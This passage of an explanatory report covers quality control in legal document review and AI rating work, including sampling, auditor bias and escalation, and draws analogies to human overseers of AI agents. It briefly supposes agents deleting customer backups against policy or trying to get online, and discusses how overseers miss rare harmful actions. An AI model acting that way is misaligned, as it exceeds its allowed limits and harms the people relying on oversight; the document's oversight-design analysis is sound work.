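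These figures describe the sample, not the whole Enron collection. The organisers included extra documents on which competing teams disagreed, so hard cases were over-represented. The authorities ruled only on appeals, so the zero for financial analysts may mean only that no competitor won an appeal.

The same arithmetic applies to an overseer of AI agents. Suppose an overseer approves 10,000 actions and blocks five harmful ones, and a thorough check finds that 0.1 per cent of the approvals were mistakes. Ten harmful actions got through, so the overseer caught only a third of the harmful actions despite the low error rate among approvals.

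### Sorting the disagreements

To find the causes, a manager can draw a random sample of items on which two reviewers, or a reviewer and a checker, disagreed. Someone who knows the case then judges each item again and writes down the reason. It is best to hide the earlier answers from that person. Barnett and Godjevac quote a warning from research on medical coding that people more readily approve a choice than make it independently.

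The manager compares the new answer with the reviewer's only at this point, then sorts the disagreements into plain errors, misread rules and arguable cases, as Grossman and Cormack did with their missed documents. A reviewer who makes a plain error needs retraining or a lighter workload. If reviewers have misread a rule, someone needs to rewrite it and recheck the items it affected. The person in charge needs to decide an arguable case, and the decision needs to be written down so that the next reviewer to meet a similar document treats it the same way.

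A manager can't always tell whether a reviewer misread the rule or the document. Wang's students had to type a brief reason for every decision, which would be too slow for a whole review but practical for a few batches. The pattern of mistakes also helps identify the cause. The manager should talk to a reviewer who makes mistakes under many different rules, but if many reviewers get the same rule wrong, its wording is probably at fault.

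A sample of 200 disagreements is enough for a rough diagnosis. If 30 per cent of them come from misread rules, the true share is probably between 24 and 36 per cent. With 50 disagreements, the range would be about 17 to 43 per cent. The manager should also give the person in charge some items twice, a few weeks apart, because that person may be inconsistent too. Neither check can reveal mistakes that everybody makes, so the sample also needs some items on which the reviewers agreed.

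Some documents are more likely than others to divide reviewers. *Document Features Predicting Assessor Disagreement*, by Chandar, Webber and Carterette, examines news articles that three people had each judged for the same search topics. Articles that moved between subjects caused more disagreement. To the researchers' surprise, so did articles that scored as easy to read. Many of these were transcripts of speeches and interviews, with short sentences but no single topic. A model using all the measures was only modestly useful for predicting disagreement. Of the five articles per topic that it ranked as most likely to divide the judges, 32 per cent had done so, compared with 22 per cent of articles chosen at random. A manager could use such a model to choose which documents get a second reading, but would still need the random sample to estimate how common each cause of disagreement is.

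A company can sort overseers' mistakes in much the same way, because it can name somebody to interpret its policy. For example, an agent might delete some old backups and the overseer might approve, although the policy forbids deleting customer data. The overseer may not have noticed the deletion, which is a plain error. Or the overseer may have thought that backups didn't count as customer data, in which case the policy needs a sentence about backups. If the people who wrote the policy can't agree on whether backups count, the policy has a gap.

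### Whether instructions, training and feedback work

The best available test found no clear benefit from rewriting the rules, though that seems the easiest remedy. The two high-school students in Webber's experiment saw the request about destroying documents in two forms. For some batches they had only the one-sentence request. For others they had five pages of guidelines with definitions and examples, which an experienced lawyer had written after dozens of hours of answering competitors' questions. Each set contained about 234 documents. Afterwards the students went back over the batches together.

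| Kappa between | One-sentence request | Five-page guidelines | One sentence, after joint re-reading | Five pages, after joint re-reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two students | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Student A and the official answers | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Student B and the official answers | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.67 |

With the longer guidelines, one student agreed more with the official answers and the other agreed less. Neither change was statistically significant. Webber designed the experiment to detect a change in kappa of about 0.23, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. He suggests that lawyers may be unable to put their idea of relevance into writing, or that readers may be unable to keep five pages of guidelines in mind.

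Discussion had a much larger effect on the students' agreement, which became almost perfect. But only Student A moved significantly closer to the official answers, perhaps because Student B, who had started out closer, won the arguments. If the less accurate student had been more persuasive, their agreement could have risen just as much while their accuracy fell. A team meeting is more useful when someone who knows the right answers attends.

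Some kinds of instruction may work better than others. Wang's students found the request about FAS 140, an accounting rule, the easiest of their four because the guidelines listed key terms to look for. They judged many of its documents correctly without feeling that they understood them. However, a late change to the study had left this request without any documents on which authorities had reversed the first reviewer, so its documents may simply have been easier.

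Hiring people with more legal training doesn't seem to help much either. Wang and Dagobert Soergel compared four law students with four library and information science students who had no legal experience. Both groups found 65 per cent of the relevant documents. The law students were a little better at rejecting irrelevant ones (88 per cent against 82) and averaged 77 correct answers out of 100, against 73 for the library students. Individuals varied far more than the groups did. Recall, measured for each student on each request, ranged from 26 to 88 per cent, and both extremes came from law students. An experiment with only eight people can't rule out a modest benefit from legal training, but it gives managers good reason to test applicants on sample documents before paying extra for a law degree.

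Slowing reviewers down isn't a dependable remedy. The students reviewed between 13 and 83 documents an hour. The faster students were less accurate on one request and more accurate on another, and speed made no difference on the other two.

Reviewers seldom get much training. Barnett and Godjevac say a new review typically begins after a day of it at most, and their seven teams disagreed widely despite sharing a briefing. The most encouraging result comes from a much slower project that Webber describes, in which six master's students re-judged 2,772 documents over six months. They started with a trial set and then met regularly to discuss corrections. They reached a kappa of 0.69, compared with 0.45 to 0.51 in Voorhees's study of information analysts. The students and analysts worked under different conditions, so the meetings may not explain the whole difference.

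Barnett and Godjevac recommend telling reviewers promptly about their mistakes, and expect this to reduce errors and the cost of correcting them later. The advice is sensible, but they didn't test it, and Webber's experiment also left out this kind of active supervision. A manager could test it cheaply by giving half the team daily corrections for two weeks, then comparing both halves on the same hidden sample.

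### When AI raters disagree

Agreement rates for AI raters are hard to find, partly because of how developers collect the data. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) compares its own collection of ratings with two well-known public ones, which contain 169,352 and 27,172 comparisons. Both public collections have only one rater per prompt, so nobody can calculate agreement from them. Agreement is somewhat easier to measure for safety ratings, because a public collection called DICES has several people judge each conversation.

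Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, built a dataset called Community Alignment that does allow the calculation. It holds 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. The researchers describe it as the first preference dataset with this kind of overlap. Raters chose among four answers, so two people choosing at random would agree 25 per cent of the time. Agreement of 55 per cent would therefore mean a kappa of 0.4, compared with 0.1 if raters had chosen between two answers.

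Low agreement between raters might not be a problem. Raters who apply a rubric the developer wrote are in much the same position as contract reviewers, because the rubric's author can say who is right. The Community Alignment raters were instead told to rely only on their own opinion and ignore what the company might want. If a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss", one rater may prefer an answer that draws on religious faith and another may prefer a secular one, and neither has made an error for a manager to correct.

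To find out how common such differences are, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries. Each person chose among four answers to each of 20 everyday requests. One was a model's ordinary answer, and the researchers picked the other three to express different values, such as tradition or secular reasoning. Preferences varied widely within every country but little between countries. The researchers then ran the same requests through 21 AI models, whose English answers clustered around secular and individualist values and matched only 41 per cent of people's preferences.

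The survey is good evidence against treating every minority choice as noise, but it may exaggerate how much individuals differ. Americans chose the ordinary answer 61 per cent of the time, and the main analysis excludes those choices. Only about 14 of each person's 20 requests concerned the values in question, so a typical American's score is based on five or six choices across two scales. With so few choices, chance alone would make scores vary widely. When Zhang and colleagues included the ordinary answers, preferences shifted towards individualist values but still varied a good deal.

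Losing these differences would matter to a developer because a model trained on the majority's choice gives everyone the majority's answer. If 60 per cent of raters prefer the secular reply to a bereaved user, a majority vote discards the other 40 per cent's choice before anyone has decided whether the model should adapt to the person it is talking to. Keeping each rater's choice lets the developer make that decision later, but it helps only if the answers raters choose from differ. Four ordinary answers from the same model often expressed much the same values, so raters who wanted something else could not show it. Zhang and colleagues got more varied sets by asking one model to write several answers at once that reflected diverse values.

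### Screening raters without correcting their taste

A developer who wants to keep honest differences of opinion still has to remove raters who click at random. Zhang and colleagues did this by testing attention separately from preference. Every Community Alignment rater began with ten training tasks, and about 9 per cent of these were attention tests in which only one of the four answers was related to the request. A rater might ask for a school science essay and see one essay, a recipe, a joke and some text about booking a cruise. The tests work like the gold items other workforces use, but they don't treat any preference as the right answer.

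Anyone who failed two attention tests had to leave. Raters worked in groups of 500 from one country, and a group couldn't start the real work until it had passed 85 per cent of its tests. Raters also had to explain their choices in writing. Auditors graded a random sample from more than 1,000 conversations, and at least 85 per cent of a group's explanations had to be of medium or high quality. Once the real work began, raters explained 28 per cent of their choices. The researchers removed people whose explanations were repeatedly poor, copied and pasted, or apparently written by AI. Altogether they removed more than 350 people.

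The raters were well paid, at $28 to $90 an hour depending on their country and education, so other developers may find it hard to be as strict. The project had no unscreened group for comparison, so it is impossible to say how much the checks improved the data. The checks may even have removed some of the variety the project wanted. Raters in all five countries had to write their explanations in English so that auditors could read them, and an auditor may mistake poor English for poor judgement. Many people over 55 also needed help by video call to use the software.

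Attention tests aren't possible when a chatbot's own users do the rating, because the company doesn't choose what they ask. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose showing each user one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model, without saying which is which. Someone who reads carefully should prefer the stronger model more often than someone who clicks at random. They write the chance of choosing the stronger model as:

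P = ½ + η(μ − ½)

Here μ is how often a fully attentive user would choose the stronger model, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full attention. If μ is 70 per cent and a user chooses the stronger model 56 per cent of the time, then η is (0.56 − 0.50) / (0.70 − 0.50), or 0.3. The company could drop that user's ratings before training on the rest.

The company can't see μ for each user. Someone who chooses the stronger model 60 per cent of the time might be fully attentive and see little difference between the two (μ = 0.6, η = 1), or might always prefer the stronger model when paying attention but pay attention only a fifth of the time (μ = 1, η = 0.2). In their main analysis, Cai and Li assume that μ is the same for everybody and estimate it from a small set of expert ratings, so a careful user who likes the weaker model's style will look careless. They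 suggest grouping similar users to reduce the problem, but a company would first need to know which differences of taste to expect.

### Raters who secretly use AI

A rater who pastes the question into a chatbot may pass an attention test and write a fluent explanation. The best recent measurements of how often this happens come from Prolific, a platform that recruits people for online research. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) took 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly and matched their ChatGPT histories with records of their 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. They looked for answers that ChatGPT had supplied or substantially shaped.

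They found such help in 1 per cent of submissions, with no sign of an increase over the three years. Although 68 per cent of the workers had used it at least once, 21 people, or 5 per cent of the group, accounted for 64 per cent of the cases. The researchers couldn't see other chatbots, which most of the workers also used, so the true rate may be higher. But they studied only regular ChatGPT users, who probably use such help more than other workers do. They also counted all help from ChatGPT, whether or not the study allowed it.

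Asking workers whether they use AI gives a much lower figure. In a separate survey of 2,500 Prolific workers, 11 per cent of those asked directly said they had ever used AI on a study. An indirect method, in which people report only how many statements on a list are true of them, gave 14 per cent. But 63 per cent of the workers surveyed used ChatGPT weekly. If 68 per cent of those weekly users had used it on a study, as in the matched records, the figure for all the workers surveyed would be at least 43 per cent. The workers in the matched records may differ from those surveyed, but a manager shouldn't rely on raters to report their own AI use.

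Rates of suspected AI use vary widely between platforms. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a short survey about drones with 250 people in the summer of 2025, recording keystrokes and pasted text. They suspected AI help from fewer than 10 per cent of people on Prolific and more than 80 per cent on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. They could not confirm these suspicions, and they also counted people who used AI only to tidy their grammar. In *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, Rilla and colleagues (2025) reported clear signs of AI, such as the phrase "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do", in up to 45 per cent of submissions to their own lab's studies.

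Cases with no person involved are rarer. Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, looked for AI agents that complete whole surveys by themselves. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), they found very few on most platforms, but chatbots appeared to have completed 16 per cent of the surveys on Mechanical Turk.

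None of these studies measured AI use among the contractors who rate answers for AI developers through companies such as Mercor. Their rate of use could well be higher than 1 per cent, because Sehgal and colleagues found more AI help on longer and better-paid tasks, and rating work is often both. Tools that look for AI-written text would miss much of this help, because about half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers. Prolific's detector, for example, checks only open-ended questions.

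Employers rarely punish workers for using AI, either. Researchers paid for 99.6 per cent of the assisted submissions, about the same as for unassisted ones. Where the instructions had plainly forbidden AI, they paid for all 60 assisted submissions that had a payment decision. Many of them probably never noticed the AI use. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from online workers, often to train or evaluate AI models. Only 44 had seen AI-written answers in their data, and they mostly relied on the style of the writing or a suspiciously fast finish to spot them. Nine people admitted to using AI to fill in the survey.

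Simple deterrents have had mixed results. Xu and Malkin found no suspected AI use among 50 Prolific workers whom they had asked not to use it, but the rate on Prolific was already so low that this could be luck. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced AI use but made the answers worse. Because a few people account for most of the cases, Sehgal and colleagues recommend tracking each worker across many tasks as well as checking individual answers. A developer could log pasted text and completion times, then talk to the few raters whose records look odd.

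Comparing raters with one another could make the problem harder to see. Two people who privately ask the same chatbot will tend to give the same answer, and the 21 models that Zhang and colleagues tested gave answers with very similar values. As more raters consulted chatbots, their kappa would rise, and a manager who watched only kappa would think the training was working.

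## Auditing samples while the work is under way

A manager can't find out whether reviewers' decisions are right by comparing reviewers with one another, because two people can make the same mistake. Someone who knows the case has to judge some of the same documents. Oehrle, in *Retrospective and Prospective Statistical Sampling in Legal Discovery*, suspects that some firms avoid such checks because they fear the result. A firm that waits until the end to check may learn that its review found 75 per cent of the responsive documents when it wanted 90. It must then certify poor work or pay for the review again. A bad result is much cheaper to fix if a manager checks each batch as it comes in, because it affects only a few days of one person's work.

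### From batch to verdict

Suppose a reviewer has just finished 2,000 documents. The manager uses software to pick a random sample of them and gives it to an auditor without the reviewer's decisions. The auditor judges each document in the sample, and the manager compares the two sets of decisions to calculate the overturn rate.

If the overturn rate is low enough, the manager accepts the batch. If not, somebody redoes it, and the manager looks into the cause before giving the reviewer more work. Before drawing the sample, the manager should decide how many errors to allow, because it is easy to excuse an extra one afterwards.

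Auditors make mistakes too, but Oehrle, who worked for the review company Cataphora, gives two reasons to trust them over the reviewers. A sample is small enough to give to a senior lawyer who knows the case and won't get tired, and small enough for people to discuss every disagreement. He reports that the reviewer's original decision sometimes turns out to be right.

The manager should draw separate samples from the "responsive" and "not responsive" decisions. Many firms used to check only the "responsive" ones. A review manager writing for Above the Law, a legal news site, recalls that in early electronic reviews the best reviewers re-read every document marked responsive, sometimes twice, "just to be sure". This could not recover a responsive document that someone had already rejected. Barnett and Godjevac suggest the habit lasted because releasing the wrong document can harm the client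 directly, while failing to release a responsive one causes trouble only if the other side finds out.

### Random samples and suspicious ones

Managers also check documents they have reason to doubt, such as those containing a word that has caused mistakes before. Levine (2015) calls this judgmental sampling in the industry guide *Statistical Sampling Applied to Electronic Discovery*. Barnett and Godjevac say law firms rely on it more than on random samples, although practice varies. In LexBlog's *statistical sampling in electronic discovery and other legal document reviews* (2019), a practitioner writes that they use random samples on nearly every project.

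Checking suspicious documents helps auditors find errors, but it doesn't reliably show how common errors are. Suppose a batch of 2,000 documents contains 60 errors, or 3 per cent, and a search for troublesome words brings up 200 documents with 40 of those errors. The auditor can correct all 40, whereas a random sample of 200 would contain about six. But a manager who took the search results as typical would conclude that 20 per cent of the batch, or 400 documents, had errors. A targeted search can also lead to an underestimate. If reviewers have missed emails that use an unexpected code word, a search for the expected words will not find those errors.

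Software that looks for likely mistakes helps people correct training data, but it too can give biased estimates of how many errors the data contains, according to *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024). A manager can use both targeted checks and random samples as long as the results stay separate. The manager can also set the size of a random sample according to how likely mistakes seem. *Quality control calculator for document review* (2015), a patent application, describes software that recommends how closely to sample a reviewer's next documents, based on the reviewer's recent accuracy and speed and the difficulty of the material.

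### How many errors to allow

A manager can decide whether to accept a batch without knowing the reviewer's exact error rate. Factories have long made such decisions by *acceptance sampling*, which the US military first used to judge equipment on delivery. The inspector checks a fixed number of items and rejects the whole delivery if too many are faulty.

A simple rule for document review is to check 50 items and accept the batch if at most two are wrong. If the reviewer's true error rate is p, the chance of accepting the batch is the chance of finding no errors, one error or two:

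P(accept) = (1 − p)⁵⁰ + 50p(1 − p)⁴⁹ + 1,225p²(1 − p)⁴⁸

The 1,225 is the number of ways to choose two items from 50. For a reviewer who gets 5 per cent of decisions wrong, the chances of zero, one and two errors in the sample are 7.7, 20.2 and 26.1 per cent, so the batch passes 54 per cent of the time. The table compares this rule with others that allow the same proportion of errors.

| Items checked | Errors allowed | Passes with 2% errors | Passes with 5% errors | Passes with 10% errors |
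|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 | 91% | 64% | 27% |
| 50 | 2 | 92% | 54% | 11% |
| 100 | 4 | 95% | 44% | 2% |
| 200 | 8 | 98% | 33% | 0.1% |

Checking 50 items catches most reviewers with a 10 per cent error rate, but only about half of those with a 5 per cent error rate. To catch about four in five reviewers with a 5 per cent error rate, while still passing 96 per cent of those with a 2 per cent error rate, the auditor would have to check about 230 items and allow up to eight errors.

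Good reviewers will sometimes fail an audit too. If 50 people each have a 2 per cent error rate and the manager audits one batch from each of them weekly, about four will fail in a typical week by chance. A single failure is a reason to look at the reviewer's mistakes, and perhaps to check more of the batch, but not to dismiss anyone. Combining four weeks of results gives the manager a sample of 200 for each person without extra auditing, provided the reviewer's standards haven't changed over that time.

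An auditor can save time by stopping once the result is clear. Under the 50-item rule, the third error decides the result, and a reviewer who is wrong 10 per cent of the time will reach it after about 30 items on average. With *sequential sampling*, the auditor calculates after every item whether to accept, reject or continue. Klie and colleagues simulated this on a set of 3,380 sentences used to train language software, about 6.4 per cent of which had labelling errors. With their stricter settings, a fixed plan required 585 checks, while the sequential plan rejected the data after an average of 92. On another dataset, whose 2 per cent error rate fell between the acceptable and unacceptable levels, the sequential plan needed 462 checks instead of 682. The savings are largest when the work is clearly good or clearly bad.

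Estimating the error rate takes more checking than deciding whether to accept or reject a batch. If an auditor checks 100 items from a batch of 1,000 and finds five errors, Klie and colleagues put the margin of error at about 4 percentage points, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 9 per cent. Doubling the sample reduces the margin only to about 2.75 points. They also warn that these calculations assume errors are independent. Vendors often give all the emails in a thread to one reviewer, who may misread the whole thread in the same way. The auditor then learns little more from checking ten emails in that thread than from checking one, so sampling by thread is safer.

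### When the auditor finds nothing wrong

A reviewer with no errors in an audited sample may still make mistakes. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n randomly chosen items are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, so if an auditor finds no errors in n items, the manager can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about that figure. This is called the *rule of three*. For 50 items, the limit is 6 per cent.

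Levine's exact figures for a large collection are close to the rule. Ruling out an error rate of 10 per cent takes 29 items with no errors, ruling out 5 per cent takes 59, and ruling out 1 per cent takes 298. The size of the collection makes little difference, since ruling out 1 per cent takes 298 checks for 100,000 documents and 277 for 2,000.

However, requiring a sample with no errors also fails some good reviewers. Levine calculates that someone with a 1 per cent error rate would fail the 29-item test about a quarter of the time. Checking 61 items and allowing up to two errors catches a reviewer with a 10 per cent error rate just as reliably, but fails one with a 1 per cent error rate no more than one time in twenty.

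The rule of three also shows how hard it is to audit people who oversee AI agents. To be confident that fewer than 0.1 per cent of an overseer's approvals are mistakes, an auditor would have to check 3,000 of them and find no mistakes. Even then, if harmful actions are rare, the overseer might still be approving most of the harmful ones.

The same problem arises in document review when responsive documents are fairly rare. Oehrle gives an invented example in which a lawyer checks a random sample of 800 documents and judges 120 responsive, including 40 of the 680 that the original review had rejected. The review has missed a third of the responsive documents, yet only 5.9 per cent of its "not responsive" decisions are wrong. If an auditor checked 50 of those decisions and allowed up to two errors, the work would pass 43 per cent of the time. The manager needs to set a much lower error limit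 for "not responsive" decisions and check many more of them.

### The Irish insurance case

*Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project*, by Harbison, Grossman and colleagues, gives an unusually detailed account of quality control in a real review. The review was for an Irish lawsuit in which the administrators of a defunct insurance company sued its auditors for about $1 billion. The insurer had more than 300 million documents. Before relying on any review method, the administrators' team spent about €3 million testing two software systems with experienced barristers, who were paid commercial rates.

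The barristers worked in pairs. The software picked out documents that seemed likely to be relevant, and learned from their decisions as they worked. Each barrister received batches of 100 or 200 documents, plus 10 per cent of the documents assigned to their partner. Both had the same briefing at the same time. The managers compared the partners' answers on the shared documents, so they could quickly see when the two were starting to judge documents differently.

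Across 12 reviews, partners agreed on between 56 and 97 per cent of the shared documents, with agreement above 80 per cent in eight reviews. The subject probably doesn't explain the lowest figure, because a different pair had agreed on 89 per cent for the same category of documents. The partners who agreed on 56 per cent did so even though they had discussed with each other what should count as relevant.

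Some barristers changed their standards as they went along, which the shared documents revealed but didn't prevent. In one review by four people, the software offered the documents most likely to be relevant first, so everyone should have run out of relevant ones at about the same time. By the 35th batch, one reviewer was marking 3 per cent of documents as relevant, two others 25 and 59 per cent, and the fourth 100 per cent. The fourth was still marking 86 per cent as relevant a dozen batches later, after the other three had finished. Harbison and colleagues found that reviewers who drifted had often come to associate certain words with relevance, usually wrongly, although their briefing notes contained the correct definition.

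A manager can watch for this kind of drift without auditing anything, by plotting the share of documents each reviewer marks relevant over time. Reviewers who receive similar batches should have similar lines. A gap between the lines doesn't show which reviewer is wrong, but the manager can use it to decide whose work to audit.

In five of the reviews, quality-control lawyers who knew the case well also judged the shared documents independently. They disagreed with the barristers about as often as the barristers disagreed with each other, and Harbison and colleagues ask whether this extra check was worthwhile. Their figures suggest it was. When two barristers give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, the quality-control lawyer must agree with one of them, so we can work out how often the lawyer disagreed with both.

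| Review | Partners agreed | First partner and lawyer agreed | Second partner and lawyer agreed | Partners agreed, lawyer disagreed (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category 1, first review | 89% | 89% | 88% | about 6% |
| Category 3 | 93% | 93% | 92% | about 4% |
| Category 5 | 74% | 72% | 69% | about 17% |
| Category 7 | 66% | 74% | 74% | about 9% |
| Category 9 | 86% | 84% | 81% | about 11% |

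In category 5, the lawyer would have reversed about one in six decisions on the shared documents even though both partners had made the same choice. A manager who compared only the partners' decisions would not have noticed a problem with any of these. The lawyers may have been wrong in some cases. But if the review is supposed to follow the legal team's idea of relevance, pairing reviewers, though a cheap way to spot problems, can't replace checking their work against that idea.

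The disagreements were not mostly about borderline documents either. In three reviews, the barristers used a four-point scale instead of yes or no. On 241 of 7,193 documents, one partner chose "strongly agree" and the other chose "not relevant". Grossman and Cormack, two of the co-authors, had developed one of the two software systems, which is a reason for caution about the comparison between systems but has less bearing on how often the barristers agreed.

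### What makes an audit too kind

The Irish lawyers judged the documents independently. Many auditors instead see the reviewer's answer and decide whether to accept it, which is faster but makes approval more likely. Barnett and Godjevac warn of this in medical coding, and approval was high in a recent audit of AI-made labels. In *RSI-Prime*, Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) had a model read the logs of AI agents that were training other models, identify each decision an agent had made and judge its quality. People then checked 400 randomly chosen records, with the model's labels and reasons visible. They accepted 98.75 per cent of the decisions it had identified, 99.5 per cent of its labels for the type of action and 97.5 per cent of its quality judgements.

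When auditors approve nearly all of a model's labels, the labels may be accurate, but a persuasive explanation can also make auditors accept a label they would never have chosen themselves. An easy way to test this is to hide the labels for half the sample. If auditors who can't see the labels disagree with the model on 15 per cent of items, and those who can see them disagree on 2 per cent, much of the approval comes from seeing the label.

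Auditors also miss errors because errors are rare. Psychologists have studied this with visual searches, in which people look for a target among other objects. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40 per cent or more of targets that appear in a tenth of the images or fewer. Miss rates have reached 30 per cent among radiologists and 95 per cent among airport baggage screeners. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that drivers are also less likely to notice road hazards when those hazards become rare.

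Reading a document is different from searching an image, so these percentages may not carry over. However, *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that in breast cancer screening, where three or four women in every 1,000 have cancer, the image stays in view until the radiologist decides to move on. A document reviewer also decides when to move on, and one who has seen 200 irrelevant documents in a row may do so too soon. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) compares searches in which targets appeared 10 and 50 per cent of the time, and attributes most misses of rare targets to wandering attention.

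An auditor looking for errors among "not responsive" decisions is also searching for something rare. If 5 per cent of the decisions are wrong and the auditor overlooks 40 per cent of the errors, the reviewer will appear to have a 3 per cent error rate. The reviewer's chance of passing the 50-item test will then rise from 54 to 81 per cent.

Telling people to slow down may not help them find rare targets. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies in visual searches, including forcing slower responses and having two people search together. Only one improved detection: occasional bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had answered correctly. It also led to more false alarms. An overseer of AI agents might do a similar exercise in a short daily session with many harmful examples and immediate feedback, though it may not work as well with agent logs.

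Incentives can have a similar effect. If a manager rewards reviewers for the number of documents they finish, careful readers are at a disadvantage. An auditor with a quota also has a reason to approve a reviewer's decision, since a reversal usually takes longer to explain. The people who check a finished review for missed documents may also have a motive to find few, because that makes the review look better.

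The review manager in Above the Law tracked speed and accuracy together, and found that documents with errors cost almost twice as much as those marked correctly the first time. A small fraction of reviewers made 80 per cent of the errors. The manager built a team with an overturn rate below 2 per cent by keeping the best reviewers from one project to the next, and never again needed more than 50 people for that client. The account gives no sample sizes, and the overturn rate can be low even when reviewers miss many documents. But it is a good argument for focusing on the cost per correct decision instead of the number of decisions per hour.

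### Gold items and blind relabelling for AI raters

AI developers audit their raters in two main ways. They can mix in *gold items*, whose right answers they already know, without telling the raters which ones they are. Or they can take a random sample of finished work and have someone more expert relabel it without seeing the first answers. Gold items let developers score raters instantly and give them all the same test, but they cover only the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to include. Blind relabelling costs more but can reveal mistakes that nobody expected.

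Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used both approaches at Amazon. Three trained raters scored each of 5,364 AI answers on six qualities, such as completeness and factual correctness. The researchers slipped in answers they had deliberately damaged, removed anyone who repeatedly failed to give these low scores, and had other raters redo their work. A more expert team also labelled a random sample of 210 answers. The ordinary raters matched the experts more than 84 per cent of the time on every quality and 91 per cent on average.

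That is a good result, but probably less impressive than it looks. All three raters gave the same score 81 per cent of the time, yet their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.28 on a kappa-like scale, because the scores were so unevenly spread. When most answers deserve high marks, a rater who gives high marks to everything will match the experts fairly often. The damaged answers are therefore useful because they test whether raters notice a bad answer at all.

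Rashkin, Clark and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind focused their audits more on raters whose work looked suspicious. For *Help Me Write a Story*, they asked 64 people to judge AI feedback on short stories. Everyone first had to pass a quiz on three stories that experts had already labelled. After each batch, the researchers checked how often each rater agreed with the others, how long the rater spent on each story and how much that time varied. They then graded the work of anyone who stood out. They discarded the answers of raters who failed these checks and had other people redo about 360 responses, roughly 6 per cent of the total. That figure is not an estimate of the error rate, because a rater who worked at a normal pace and made the same mistakes as everyone else would not have stood out.

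Blind labelling can also help decide which items to use as gold. *BenchPreS* (2026) tests whether an AI model that remembers a user's preferences knows when not to apply them, for instance in a formal letter. Three people labelled each item without seeing its creators' labels, and the researchers kept only the items all three agreed on. This removes questions that have no clear answer, such as whether an unusual layout makes a formal message easier to read or less appropriate. But raters who do well on the remaining items have only shown that they can handle clear cases.

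Many rating tasks have no right answer, as Cai and Li point out, so developers may look for inconsistent raters instead. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two sets of human ratings used to train AI models. Excluding highly inconsistent raters changed the majority's view of whether something was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts, and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the inconsistency leaned in a particular direction, whereas answers from raters clicking at random would have tended to cancel out. A developer who removes raters after an audit should compare the results with and without them before deciding which to use.

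Gold items are especially valuable for overseers, because real harmful actions may be too rare to audit by random sampling. If one action in 1,000 is harmful and an auditor checks 300 at random, the sample will contain no harmful actions about three-quarters of the time. If the manager instead plants 50 harmful actions over several weeks and the overseer catches 40, the estimated catch rate is 80 per cent, plus or minus about 11 points. This works only if the planted actions resemble real ones, because an overseer who learns to recognise the tests will score well and may still miss real harmful actions.

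An auditor who checks only existing labels will also miss anything that nobody labelled. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the auditors of their 400 records could judge the decisions the model had identified, but not count the ones it had overlooked. To count those, the auditors would have needed to take random stretches of the original logs, list the decisions themselves and only then compare their lists with the model's. An auditor of human overseers has to do the same. If an automatic filter sends the overseer 500 alerts, checking how the overseer handled them won't reveal a harmful action that never triggered an alert, so some of the sample has to come from the agents' full logs.

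## Passing hard cases up to more senior reviewers

Review teams let reviewers pass a hard document to someone with more authority or expertise, which managers call *escalation*. Teams do this because an audit is little help to a contract reviewer who can't tell whether an email is privileged. Audits cover only a sample of decisions, usually after the reviewer has moved on to other documents.

A hard document usually goes first to a quality-control reviewer on the vendor's staff. That person answers questions that the written protocol already covers and sends legal questions to the privilege team or an associate at the law firm. The senior lawyer who will sign the response should see only the few questions that affect the whole review, such as whether calendar invitations count as responsive. The manager then has to give every reviewer the answer, because others will meet the same kind of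 document. Somebody also has to find and recheck the invitations that reviewers marked before the lawyer's answer.

### What sends an item up

Four kinds of trigger are common, and each misses something.

| Trigger | Example in document review | Example in AI oversight | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category | Every email to or from the company's lawyers goes to the privilege team | Every form an agent wants to send to a public authority waits for approval | Items that nobody recognises as belonging to the category |
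| Doubt | A reviewer marks an email "unsure" | An overseer can't tell whether a chemistry question comes from a student | Mistakes people make with confidence |
| Disagreement | Two reviewers mark the same email differently | Two raters give the same answer very different scores | Mistakes both people make |
| Software prompt | A reviewer rejects an email that software ranked as probably relevant | A monitor flags an agent that is trying to get online | Anything the software also overlooks |

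Categories are the easiest trigger to enforce, because the reviewer doesn't have to notice that a case is hard. Reviewers can also use them to send an item to a different kind of expert, as they do with a privilege flag. An AI company likewise needs a chemist for some conversations and someone trained to assess threats for others, because a more experienced general reviewer might be no better at judging them than the first reviewer.

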